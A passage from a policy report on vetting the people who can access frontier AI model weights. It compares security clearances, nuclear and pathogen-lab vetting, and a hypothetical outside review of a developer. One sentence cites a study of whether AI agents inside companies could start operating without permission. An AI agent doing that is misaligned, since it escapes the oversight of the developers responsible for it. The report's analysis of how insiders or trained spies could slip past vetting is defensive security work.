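Calder can't apply for a clearance on her own, and the developer can't request one just to get a better background check. The contractor rule allows a request only when access to classified information is essential to a classified contract. Most model weights are not classified, so an engineer who can copy them has no official need for a clearance. The rule also requires contractors to request as few clearances as possible and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees" for future work.

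The developer also needs a clearance as a company. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the developer must be organised and located in the United States. Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official all need their own clearances.

Anil Rao, the hypothetical Indian researcher, faces a further barrier because clearances normally require US citizenship. A green card would free him from export licensing but would not make him eligible for an ordinary clearance. In rare cases, the government can grant a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" for a specific contract, if the person has unusual skills that the work urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. The authorization doesn't cover top secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country. Rao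 also couldn't get temporary access while he waited for a decision.

Some frontier developers have cleared staff. When OpenAI announced in January 2025 that US national laboratories would use its models, it said researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. That June, Anthropic announced models for classified government work, which probably also required cleared staff. Neither company appears to have published how many cleared staff it has, or whether they can access its most valuable weights.

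Former intelligence officers lose their access to classified information when they leave government, and a new employer needs a classified contract before that access can be restored. Hiring them therefore doesn't show that a developer does classified work. The contractor rule forbids companies to use their facility clearances in advertising, but they may advertise jobs that require a clearance, so a job advertisement could be the best public sign that a developer does classified work.

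### What makes clearances checkable

Agencies must enter every clearance decision, including any exception, in one of a few central databases. If Calder moved to another cleared contractor, its security officer could look up her eligibility without asking for her old file or relying on her word. The new employer would learn the decision and the type of investigation behind it, but nothing about the fraud. This lookup solves much of the problem that redacted files pose for a private evaluator.

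These records are useful because agencies judge clearances by common criteria. An agency generally has to accept another's decision if the earlier investigation was thorough enough and nothing important has come up since. Within the Defense Department, accepting someone who already has a clearance takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The government also publishes most of the rules. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* links to the adjudicative guidelines and to the directives on lie detectors, reporting duties and social media.

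The government inspects the employers too. Under the National Industrial Security Program, which protects classified information held by contractors, officials can examine a company's premises and records, sometimes without warning. A company that refuses loses its eligibility. Each company must also inspect itself at least once a year, write a report and have its senior manager certify in writing that it has fixed any problems. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that in the 2025 financial year the government carried out more than 4,600 reviews and DCSA documented 815 security violations by contractors.

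The government reviews foreign ownership separately, because vetting each employee doesn't help if a foreign shareholder can tell the company what to do. The contractor declares its foreign owners, debts, income and other ties on a form, and must report material changes. This review could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both taken money from investors backed by Gulf states. If a foreign investor had too few votes to elect a director, the board might only have to certify every year that the investor had no access to classified information. If the investor was entitled to a board seat but did not control the company, the government might require at least one cleared American as an outside director.

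A reviewer would learn little from any of this about a developer's commercial models. An inspector visiting because of Calder's classified contract would examine how the developer protected that work, but would have no general duty to look at the cluster where researchers train the next model.

| | Private vetting of a developer's staff | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The person's consent, within federal and state employment law | Statutes and executive orders, with a government sponsor |
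| Sources reached | Mostly courts, past employers, universities and public sources | These, plus FBI fingerprint records, federal databases, intelligence records and interviews |
| Criteria | The employer's own, within the law | Thirteen published guidelines |
| Re-checks | Whenever the employer chooses | Continuous, with a new questionnaire every five years |
| Appeal | A right to dispute the vendor's report, and sometimes to reply before a rejection | Written reasons and a review, but little help from the courts |
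| Who can confirm the result | The employer, and any outsider it lets see the evidence | Government agencies and authorised contractor staff, but not the public |

### Where the system falls short

The central records can be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that seven agencies were required to report to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances. It found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. Five of the agencies had entered different figures for the number of people with clearances in two fields that should have matched.

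The auditors also found that DCSA had been understating delays since 2020. It reported average times for the fastest 90 percent of cases, but removed a different slowest tenth for each phase, which made every phase look faster than it was. It should have removed the slowest tenth once and averaged each phase over the remaining cases. One agency's average time to start a case appeared as 28 days instead of 36. The error affected about 95 percent of clearances across the government. DCSA changed its method for data from the 2025 financial year onwards, and the council now reports on all cases.

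The council's main report puts DCSA's backlog in mid-2026 at 121,000 cases, but its supplement for the same quarter gives more than 152,000. The larger number may include follow-up on continuous-vetting alerts, which grew from 9,000 to 27,000 cases in the quarter, but that would not explain the whole gap.

GAO could test whether the summaries matched the agencies' case records, but not whether those records were true. A SOC 2 auditor who sees "complete" beside Calder's name has much the same problem.

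Nobody has a good measure of how thorough the investigations are. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018 partly for that reason, and in 2025 it found that the Director's office still used its data to assess only progress on speed. The office does send teams to read case files and interview staff at about 30 agencies or parts of agencies a year. But more than 100 agencies take part in the process, and each can tolerate different risks. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept an issue that another rejects under the same guidelines.

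Continuous vetting sometimes finds problems faster than officials can resolve them. ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. Industry representatives told DCSA that some people with unresolved alerts were still working in trusted positions, and that contractors could not reliably predict when the agency would settle their cases. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting.

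An alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a September report by the department's inspector general. The department disputes that these employees spent years in national security positions without proper vetting.

DCSA inspects contractors less often than Defense Department guidance calls for, which is generally every 12 or 18 months. It oversees more than 12,500 facilities, so at 4,600 reviews a year, visiting each one once would take about two years and nine months. In 2019, DCSA created a central office to reduce its regional inspectors' workload, partly by overseeing sites that hold no classified material. In all 12 discussion groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants complained that the central office had too few people. The department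 told GAO in August 2026 that it would finish addressing the problem by September 2027.

Clearance decisions have also been biased. For decades the government treated homosexuality as grounds for refusal, until a 1995 executive order forbade discrimination by sexual orientation. The State Department barred some diplomats with clearances from working on countries where they had family or other ties. Asian American staff complained that they were disproportionately affected, and in 2023 the department stopped attaching these restrictions to clearances. Under the current guidelines, adjudicators must not discriminate by race or national origin, but they must consider which country an applicant's relatives live in. This may be reasonable when a hostile government could threaten those relatives, but it will affect recent immigrants most. The government doesn't appear to publish refusal rates by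 race or national origin, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

The public sees little of the other evidence either. Privacy law protects individual files, and the government can withhold the names of confidential sources even from the applicant. It doesn't normally publish its inspection reports on particular contractors. The main exception is the Defense Department's appeal decisions in contractors' cases, which it posts online without the applicants' names. These decisions show how judges weighed a debt or a foreign relative, but they cover only people whose clearances the government had challenged, not the far larger number it approved.

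## Vetting private workers with government help

Most people at frontier developers can't get a security clearance, and a commercial background check misses much of what the government knows. In the United States, nuclear power companies and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens must vet certain workers with the FBI's help, whether or not the work is classified. AI developers have no equivalent, although the White House has offered them help with vetting.

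### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, requires operators to have "high assurance" that certain workers are trustworthy and reliable. The rule, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, covers anyone who can enter a plant's protected areas without an escort and anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from another site. A similar rule for AI would cover a cloud administrator who never enters the data centre.

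The operator first needs the worker's signed consent, which must cover sharing its findings with other operators. It then confirms the worker's identity, reviews their credit history, has a psychologist assess them, speaks to referees outside their family and questions their employers from the past three years. If a past employer doesn't reply within three business days, the operator must record this and find another source. If the worker has lived abroad and has less than seven years of US credit history, the operator must document its attempts to get financial information from the other country.

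The operator also gets the worker's FBI record by submitting fingerprints. Suppose Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer with a nine-year-old fraud conviction, applied to the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Her record would include the conviction if police had fingerprinted her and reported the arrest. A plant official would then decide whether the conviction made her untrustworthy. A companion rule forbids officials to refuse a worker solely because of an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome, which gives workers some protection against gaps in FBI files.

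Access then depends on continuing checks. Supervisors review each worker every year, and everyone with access must pass an exam on recognising worrying behaviour and report any they see. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for jobs such as network administrator and armed guard. If a re-check is late, the operator must withdraw the person's access until it is finished. A manager must re-approve the list of people who can enter the most sensitive areas at least every 31 days. An AI developer could copy these last two rules for its model weights without government help.

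The sharing rules would be much harder to copy. An operator that discovers something alarming about a worker who also has access to another plant must tell that plant the same day. Someone refused access at one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, until they have been fully vetted again. By contrast, an AI developer that dismissed an engineer for copying files might tell her next employer only her job title and dates of employment.

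NRC inspectors and the operator's auditors can read the vetting files without asking each worker for permission. The operator must have its programme audited about every two years by people who don't run it and are independent of those who do. If contractors do some of the vetting off site, the operator must audit that work about once a year. Its contracts must let it audit those contractors and their subcontractors without warning and take away copies of documents. These rules remove most of the legal and contractual obstacles that an evaluator would face at an AI developer, but they don't give the public access to any of this information.

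The system has missed people. In 2010 Yemen arrested Sharif Mobley, an American suspected of links to al-Qaeda, who had passed the checks to work as a labourer at several US plants between 2002 and 2008. Nothing public suggests that he harmed a plant, and his views may have changed after some of the checks. The NRC had already tightened its requirements after the attacks of September 2001, according to its *Access authorization*. In February 2026 it reminded operators to verify the immigration status of foreign workers before giving them unescorted access (*Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals*, 2026). The rule has long required this step, but the reminder suggests that the NRC thought some plants might be missing it.

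### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Employers decide whom to trust at nuclear plants, but the government makes that decision for laboratories that hold "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax. Its legal authority comes from a 2002 bioterrorism law and a criminal statute that bars "restricted persons" from access.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains the procedure. The laboratory requests an identification number for the worker, who sends a form and fingerprints directly to the FBI. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases, and gives the results to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the US Department of Agriculture, which run the programme together. One of these agencies then tells the laboratory whether the worker may have access, but the laboratory doesn't receive the FBI's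 findings.

The statutory bars leave little room for judgment. They cover, among others, people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, and anyone a court has committed to a mental institution. Calder's fraud conviction would bar her if the offence carried a possible sentence of more than a year, however old the conviction was and even though the court gave her only probation.

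Anil Rao, the hypothetical Indian researcher, would be eligible once he was in the United States on a valid visa. An Iranian researcher on the same visa would not, because the statute bars citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. The programme can also refuse someone whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being a foreign agent, a check that no commercial vendor can make.

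Approval lasts up to three years, and the programme can cancel it at any time. The worker keeps the same identification number when changing jobs, so a second laboratory can use it to confirm the approval without repeating the check. Cleaners and repair crews without approval can enter only if the laboratory locks the pathogens away from them or an approved person escorts them. The escort must have the "means and ability" to stop them taking anything. Microsoft's digital escorts would have struggled to meet that standard because many could not understand the commands they were entering.

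The early failures were administrative. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), the FBI had 3,855 applications waiting in November 2003, a few months after it set up the unit that runs the checks. Of these, 628 had waited more than 45 days. By June 2004 the FBI had reduced the total to 401.

A more serious weakness is that the bars cover only what is already on record. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The letters came before the FBI checks began, but Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years afterwards. He had a history of psychiatric treatment, but the law bars people on mental health grounds only if a court has committed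 them or found them mentally unfit. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must now also run their own suitability programmes, which can consider behaviour that isn't in the FBI's databases.

| | Nuclear plant | Pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The plant's operator | A federal agency, after an FBI check |
| What the employer learns | The whole file, including the FBI record | Whether the person may have access |
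| Calder's old fraud conviction | An official weighs it | It bars her |
| Repeat checks | Every three or five years, with yearly reviews | Every three years |
| Who can confirm the result | Federal inspectors and other operators | The federal programme and other registered laboratories |
| If the person objects | Independent review within the company | Written appeal to the programme within 180 days |

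### What the White House has offered

Neither system covers AI developers, but the government has said it may help them with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave several agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as something these partnerships may include. Because this help is optional, the agencies could have met the 3 October deadline without providing any.

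No agency appears to have announced any vetting help since then. Unannounced help might exist, because the government has kept much of its work with developers private. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new process for advanced AI remained confidential. The same month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in a voluntary programme to test models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

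According to Constantin, Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its employees for internal risks, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic also told the Financial Times that its personnel vetting is strict. Former intelligence and FBI staff should be better than most at interviewing candidates and spotting a false history, but they lose access to government databases when they leave.

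Other recent initiatives have focused on the models. In September the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, none of which involves vetting staff. A framework from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

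*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to the nuclear approach. It proposes that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and station independent examiners inside the companies. If the safeguards for the higher levels included staff vetting, the examiners could check the vetting files much as NRC inspectors do.

The FBI runs fingerprint checks for private employers only where a law authorises them, and a presidential memorandum can't replace such a law or override California's limits on background reports. The agencies could help most easily by searching records they already hold, with the employee's written consent.

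### The SL5 standard's private levels

A developer without government help could follow the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the closest a private employer can feasibly get to a security clearance. The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the model weights at level 5. The employer reviews each job's level at least once a year and re-screens people every 13 to 18 months, with those in the most sensitive jobs re-screened most often.

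| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A long disclosure form, a confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their referees, and notice of travel |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, and restrictions after leaving |

The middle levels address the problems in Linwei Ding's case at Google better than the background check does. Level 3 would have required him to disclose his post at a Chinese start-up, and level 4 his five months in China. He might have lied, but Google could then have checked his declarations against its travel and login records.

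Only people at level 5 may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. This protects the weights even if the vetting fails for one person, though not if an intelligence service has recruited both.

The standard leaves open whether private vetting is enough. It is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion. An intelligence service with those resources could train a candidate for the interviews and supply its own people as referees. An employer checking only private sources would have little chance of discovering this.

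Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information sharing, and new legal authority. Classified contracts would cover only the staff who need classified information for that work, because the rules forbid companies from collecting extra clearances. Information sharing could begin under the June memorandum and cover many more people, but the government could stop it at any time. A statute would take longest, but could give developers a lasting right to government help.

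Also, no outside body would assign the levels. A developer's own staff would decide who belongs at level 5, so a reviewer who saw "level 5" in a file would still need to examine the developer's vetting.

### Sending a recommendation without the findings

In a Just Security article on foreign AI talent, the lawyers Khawam and Schnabel propose a middle course in which developers would match the depth of vetting to each person's access. They would judge the few people who could move model weights by criteria adapted from security clearance criteria. Where the government helped with vetting, it would keep the sensitive findings and send the developer only a recommendation about access.

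Government help would address a problem in California, where ICRAA, the state law on background reports, lets a candidate ask for a copy of an outside firm's findings. A federal agency that did not charge for its help would probably fall outside ICRAA, which covers those who supply reports for money. A spy who applied for a job would then learn, at most, that the agency had recommended against access.

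But the developer would have trouble defending a decision based on the recommendation. Suppose an agency advises against giving Rao access to the weights and won't explain why. If the developer withdraws his job offer and Rao sues for national-origin discrimination, the developer has no evidence that he did anything wrong. The national security exception in federal discrimination law probably wouldn't help, because it applies only when the government has imposed a security requirement, and the developer would only have asked for advice. If the advice rested on an old conviction, the developer also couldn't make the individual assessment that California requires, since it wouldn't know about the conviction.

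Congress could solve some of these problems by overriding state law. Khawam and Schnabel suggest overriding only the procedures that obstruct security checks, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Lyons, the former CIA officer, asked for broader federal authority for technology companies to check for foreign influence. The narrower version would leave most workers' rights alone but might not achieve its purpose, because ICRAA's seven-year limit on adverse information could survive if Congress overrode only the rules on disclosure, consent and copies.

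A statute modelled on the nuclear rule could go further by requiring the check, authorising FBI fingerprinting and specifying which records the developer must consider. It would also bring the job within the exemptions in California's hiring laws. In return, the developer would have to accept federal inspection.

### Objections to government help

Secret judgments are hard to contest. A nuclear operator must tell a refused worker the grounds and arrange an impartial review by managers who weren't involved. A refused laboratory worker can appeal, but the appeal must set out its factual basis, which is difficult without knowing what an intelligence agency suspects. The *FAQ* explains how to request one's FBI record, which would help only if the problem was in it. Both systems keep the worker away from sensitive work during the review. The June memorandum offers less, since it mentions no appeal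 and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

Supporters can reply that the recommendation concerns access, so the person need not lose their job. This is a fair answer for a researcher who can move to a project that doesn't involve the weights, but a poor one for an engineer whose whole job is running the training cluster. A better safeguard would be an appeal to officials who can read the classified evidence and did not make the original recommendation. The Defense Department already gives contractors' employees a hearing when it proposes to refuse them a clearance.

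Government vetting might also drive away foreign researchers. Khawam and Schnabel warn that presuming every foreigner is a risk would push talent abroad, and note that China recruits researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country, through programmes such as Qiming. They argue that vetting is the alternative to exclusion, because an employer that can examine someone's contacts and conduct has less reason to rely on nationality. The two existing systems give this argument some support, since neither requires US citizenship or excludes Indian or Chinese citizens as a group.

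Whether that would hold for AI depends on how officials used their discretion. Before the June order to Anthropic, some had suggested barring foreign staff from frontier models. An agency that agreed could recommend against nearly every Chinese applicant without announcing a policy, and each refusal would look like an individual judgment. Publishing yearly refusal rates by nationality would reveal such a pattern, as long as the groups were large enough to protect individuals' privacy.

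The objection about power over companies is stronger. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One such policy is that no company should be able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* connects the clause to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence have roles in both ending contracts and helping with vetting, so an official in a dispute with a developer could delay its vetting requests.

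Formal independence might not prevent this. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, nominally an independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Unintended delays can also hurt a company, as the FBI's early backlog of laboratory workers showed.

Most developers would probably follow the government's recommendations every time, even though the partnerships are voluntary and the developer makes the final decision. A developer that ignored an unfavourable recommendation and then lost its weights would have a lot to explain to its investors and customers. The nuclear system gives the government less power over individual hiring decisions, because the FBI supplies a record and the operator judges it. A law for AI could do the same with criminal records and reserve secret recommendations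 for intelligence about foreign recruitment. It could also set a deadline for the government to answer and let developers complain to an inspector general.

### Confirming a recommendation and judging it

A bare recommendation is easier to confirm than a private vetting file. If 92 people can access a developer's weights, a reviewer could, with the agency's cooperation, send it their names and ask whether and when it issued a favourable recommendation for each. She would not need to read anyone's criminal record or rely on the developer's paperwork. If the agency had recommendations for only 89, she would know which three people to ask about.

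But the reviewer would learn very little about the quality of the vetting. The same "favourable" might mean that investigators looked closely at someone's foreign contacts and found nothing wrong, or that a clerk searched for a name and got no results. The difference is large for Rao, who has lived in four other countries. If the agency's process would expose one in ten recruited insiders, a favourable recommendation lowers the chance that he is one by about 10 percent. If it would expose six in ten, the chance falls by about 60 percent.

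The agency could publish the minimum searches behind each recommendation without revealing what they found. It could also distinguish "we found nothing of concern" from "we have too little information", which would matter most for people who had recently arrived. Someone with access to the findings would still have to check the agency's work. The Justice Department's inspector general could examine how the FBI vetted laboratory workers because the office had access to the programme. An evaluator hired by an AI developer would not have such access at an intelligence agency.

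## What evidence an outside reviewer could assemble

No published outside assessment of a frontier developer appears to have examined how the company vets its staff. A reviewer invited by a developer could still learn a lot from evidence she can lawfully obtain, as the hypothetical review below illustrates.

### What outsiders have assessed so far

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, none of them about staff screening. The graders used public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful.

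Some assessors have had much better access, but they used it to study AI systems rather than people. METR (2026) saw non-public material when it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave confidential information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. Developers could likewise show outsiders confidential material about vetting, with personal details removed, and let them publish unfavourable findings.

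An Illinois law signed in July requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 at the earliest, according to WSGR Data Advisor, and the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary. But the audits will test whether developers follow their own published frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A developer whose framework doesn't mention background checks could pass without the auditor checking any personnel files. Members of Congress have drafted a bill that would also require audits, by organisations the federal government licenses (DLA Piper, 2026).

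### Listing who has access

Suppose a developer with 3,000 employees and 400 contractors asks a reviewer to assess how well it vets the people who can access its model weights. Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer who joined through a staffing agency, works there.

The reviewer starts with the systems that hold the weights, because human resources may not know who can access the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that a developer keeps many versions of its models, sometimes including custom ones in a customer's data centre, so she asks for a list of every place that holds a copy. Then she watches an administrator export a list of the accounts that can read the weights, manage their encryption keys or give other people access. She also asks for the account list as it stood before the developer knew about the review, in case anyone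 has since removed accounts to hide them.

The export contains 171 accounts. Fourteen are second accounts for people already on the list, and nine belong to automated software, which leaves 148 people. Another two people, both engineers, know the passwords to the automated accounts, so the total is 150. Human resources had listed only 127 people whose jobs involve the weights. It had missed 15 contractors and 8 employees who kept their access after changing jobs.

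The reviewer can test the list by checking that it includes everyone who, according to the logs, opened the weights in the previous three months. She can also have the administrator give a dummy account the same permissions and repeat the export, then check that the account appears. Her findings cannot cover the cloud provider's administrators, because the list does not include them.

### Matching people to checks

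The developer's privacy officer gives each person a code. The access team lists the codes with the date each person got access, and human resources separately lists the codes with the date of each completed check. The reviewer compares the two lists for every code, rather than a sample, without seeing names or the results of the checks.

The reviewer finds a completed check for 138 of the 150 people. For another 7, all contractors, the developer has only a supplier's assurance that it checked them. The developer has no record of a check for the remaining 5. Of the 138 checks, 126 came before the person got access and 12 afterwards.

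A missing record doesn't prove that nobody ran a check. Two of the five joined more than six years ago, and the developer may have lawfully destroyed their files. Two others came from a start-up the developer bought, and the start-up's former manager confirms that it never screened anyone. The fifth is Calder. Her old agency and the developer each confirm that they left the check to the other.

### Reading the criteria and the decisions

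The developer's adjudication criteria fill two pages. They list the offences that matter most, such as fraud and theft of trade secrets, and leave the final decision to a security manager. They do not explain how to handle an unfinished search or undeclared foreign income. The same criteria apply to a receptionist and to someone who holds the encryption keys, whereas Thiergart and colleagues say developers should match vetting to the sensitivity of the job. The developer rewrote the document three weeks before the review began, so the reviewer also asks for the version used for earlier decisions.

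She then looks at borderline decisions, in which a report or an interview raised a concern. The developer has logged 40 in two years, including decisions to reject applicants. She picks 20 and reads the developer's own notes, with identifying details blacked out and each offence described only by its type and age. Fourteen give reasons, and six contain only the word "approved". California law doesn't require written reasons, so those six decisions may be lawful, but she can't tell whether anyone considered the concerns.

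Two experienced adjudicators from outside the company judge the other 14 cases under the criteria, and their joint decision matches the developer's in 12. This 86 percent agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer and the outsiders would agree 68 percent of the time if each approved 80 percent of cases at random (0.8² + 0.2²).

The log could leave out embarrassing cases. To check, the reviewer asks the screening vendor how many of its reports in those two years listed a criminal record, a total that identifies nobody. The vendor counts 31, but the log has only 28 cases that began with such a report, so three reports may have gone unread.

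### Asking the vendor and the screeners

With the developer's permission, the vendor sends the reviewer the start and finish dates for each coded check, without the results. The dates confirm 134 of the 138 checks. In the other four cases, a court search was still unfinished, but someone in human resources had marked the check complete.

| Finding | People |
|---|---|
| Vendor confirms a check finished before access | 123 |
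| Vendor confirms a check finished after access | 11 |
| Developer recorded a check as complete, but a search was unfinished | 4 |
| Only a supplier ran a check | 7 |
| No record | 5 |
| Total | 150 |

The reviewer asks the suppliers for similar confirmation and gets it for five of their seven workers. The firm that employs the other two refuses because it promised its staff confidentiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The firm's promise may be adequate justification, so she records the two workers as unconfirmed rather than unchecked.

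She also interviews five screeners and two system administrators without their managers present. She asks about particular cases, such as the last time a check was late, because rehearsed answers are harder to give to such questions. Two screeners separately say that when a training run is short of engineers, a manager asks an administrator to give engineers access before human resources finishes checking them. An administrator confirms this, and the practice probably explains most of the late checks.

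Staff may still be reluctant to criticise their employer, so the reviewer could give employees and contractors a confidential way to contact her. Mitch and colleagues list whistleblower reports as one way a government regulator could verify AI developers' security.

### Testing the process with volunteers

So far the reviewer knows that most checks took place, but not whether they would catch anything. To find out, she recruits 30 volunteers from outside the company to apply for jobs with access to the weights. She plants a discrepancy in 24 of the applications and none in the other six.

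The test needs careful design to stay lawful. Each volunteer gives the vendor written instructions to supply a report, since the developer isn't really hiring anyone. The vendor's management and one of the developer's executives agree to the test in advance, but the screeners don't know when it will happen. Nobody forges a document or uses a stranger's identity. The test stops before the volunteers would fill in Form I-9, because a false statement on that form is a crime. None of the volunteers gets access to the weights.

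| Planted discrepancy | Who should notice | Caught, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Job dates stretched to hide a 14-month gap | Vendor | 5 |
| A real, recent conviction under an earlier surname, which the volunteer left off the form | Vendor | 3 |
| One person does the video interview and another comes to the office | Interviewer | 4 |
| A company the volunteer owns but did not declare | Developer's security team | 1 |

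The screeners also raise a concern about one of the six volunteers whose records contain no planted discrepancies. The reviewer needs this group for comparison, because a process that flagged everyone would also catch every planted discrepancy.

When the screeners miss something, the reviewer can find out why by comparing the vendor's report with the developer's decision. In two of the three missed convictions, the vendor never searched the right state. In the third, the vendor reported the conviction but nobody at the developer acted on it, a problem that a new vendor would not fix.

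Six volunteers are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Catching three of six is consistent with a true rate from about 12 to 88 percent, and estimating one rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 volunteers. The test is also weak evidence of whether vetting would catch a candidate trained by an intelligence service, who would make fewer mistakes than these volunteers.

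### How far the evidence goes

The reviewer can confirm that the developer has a vetting policy and establish when it last changed. She can also conclude that staff sometimes ignore the policy, because two screeners and an administrator described the same shortcut.

The reviewer can establish whether checks were completed for nearly all of the 150 people on the list. At least 134 had a finished check from the developer's vendor, and at least three, including Calder, had none from the developer or their earlier employer. If the developer has announced that it vets everyone with access to its weights, the announcement is false. She can't conclude that the other 3,250 workers were checked at the same rate, or that the list will still be accurate next month.

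The reviewer can partly establish how accurate the vetting is. The vendor can miss a conviction under an earlier surname, and the security team is probably poor at finding undeclared companies. But missing three of six planted convictions doesn't mean that half of the developer's clear reports are wrong, since most of the 150 probably have no conviction to find.

The reviewer learns almost nothing about whether any particular person would steal the weights. The five people without vetting records are no more suspicious than their colleagues, but the developer should suspend their access until it has vetted them.

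All of this assumes that the developer isn't running an elaborate deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can find careless practice, but could still miss a long-running fraud. The invented review is closest to the second level. If the developer had kept a secret copy of the weights on a separate system, the reviewer would probably not have identified the people with access to it.

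### Ranking the evidence

The table starts with the most useful evidence.

| Evidence | How hard it is to fake | What it says about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Planted discrepancies | Hard, if the screeners don't know the timing | A great deal |
| Access list matched to the vendor's dates | Hard, unless the vendor helps | Whether and when checks finished, but not how good they were |
| Redacted decisions chosen by the reviewer | Moderately hard, since staff could write the reasons later | A great deal about judgment |
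| Separate interviews with screeners | Moderately hard, since several people would have to tell the same story | A fair amount about everyday practice |
| Written criteria | Easy | A little |
| The developer's public statement | Very easy | Almost nothing |

Evidence that is hard to fake isn't always informative. An export licence, for example, would be difficult to forge, but it doesn't show how the developer vetted anyone. The redacted decisions show more about the developer's judgment than the vendor's dates do, but they are easier to fake because the developer writes them itself. The reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for the original files, with the dates on which staff created and edited them.

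A reviewer with only a week should ask for the access list and the vendor's dates, which would be enough to find Calder. The volunteer test would take months and is the part a developer is most likely to refuse, because it involves deceiving the developer's staff and could produce an embarrassing number. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a second-level audit of a developer's systems and practices would cost $1 million or more. A review of vetting alone should cost much less.
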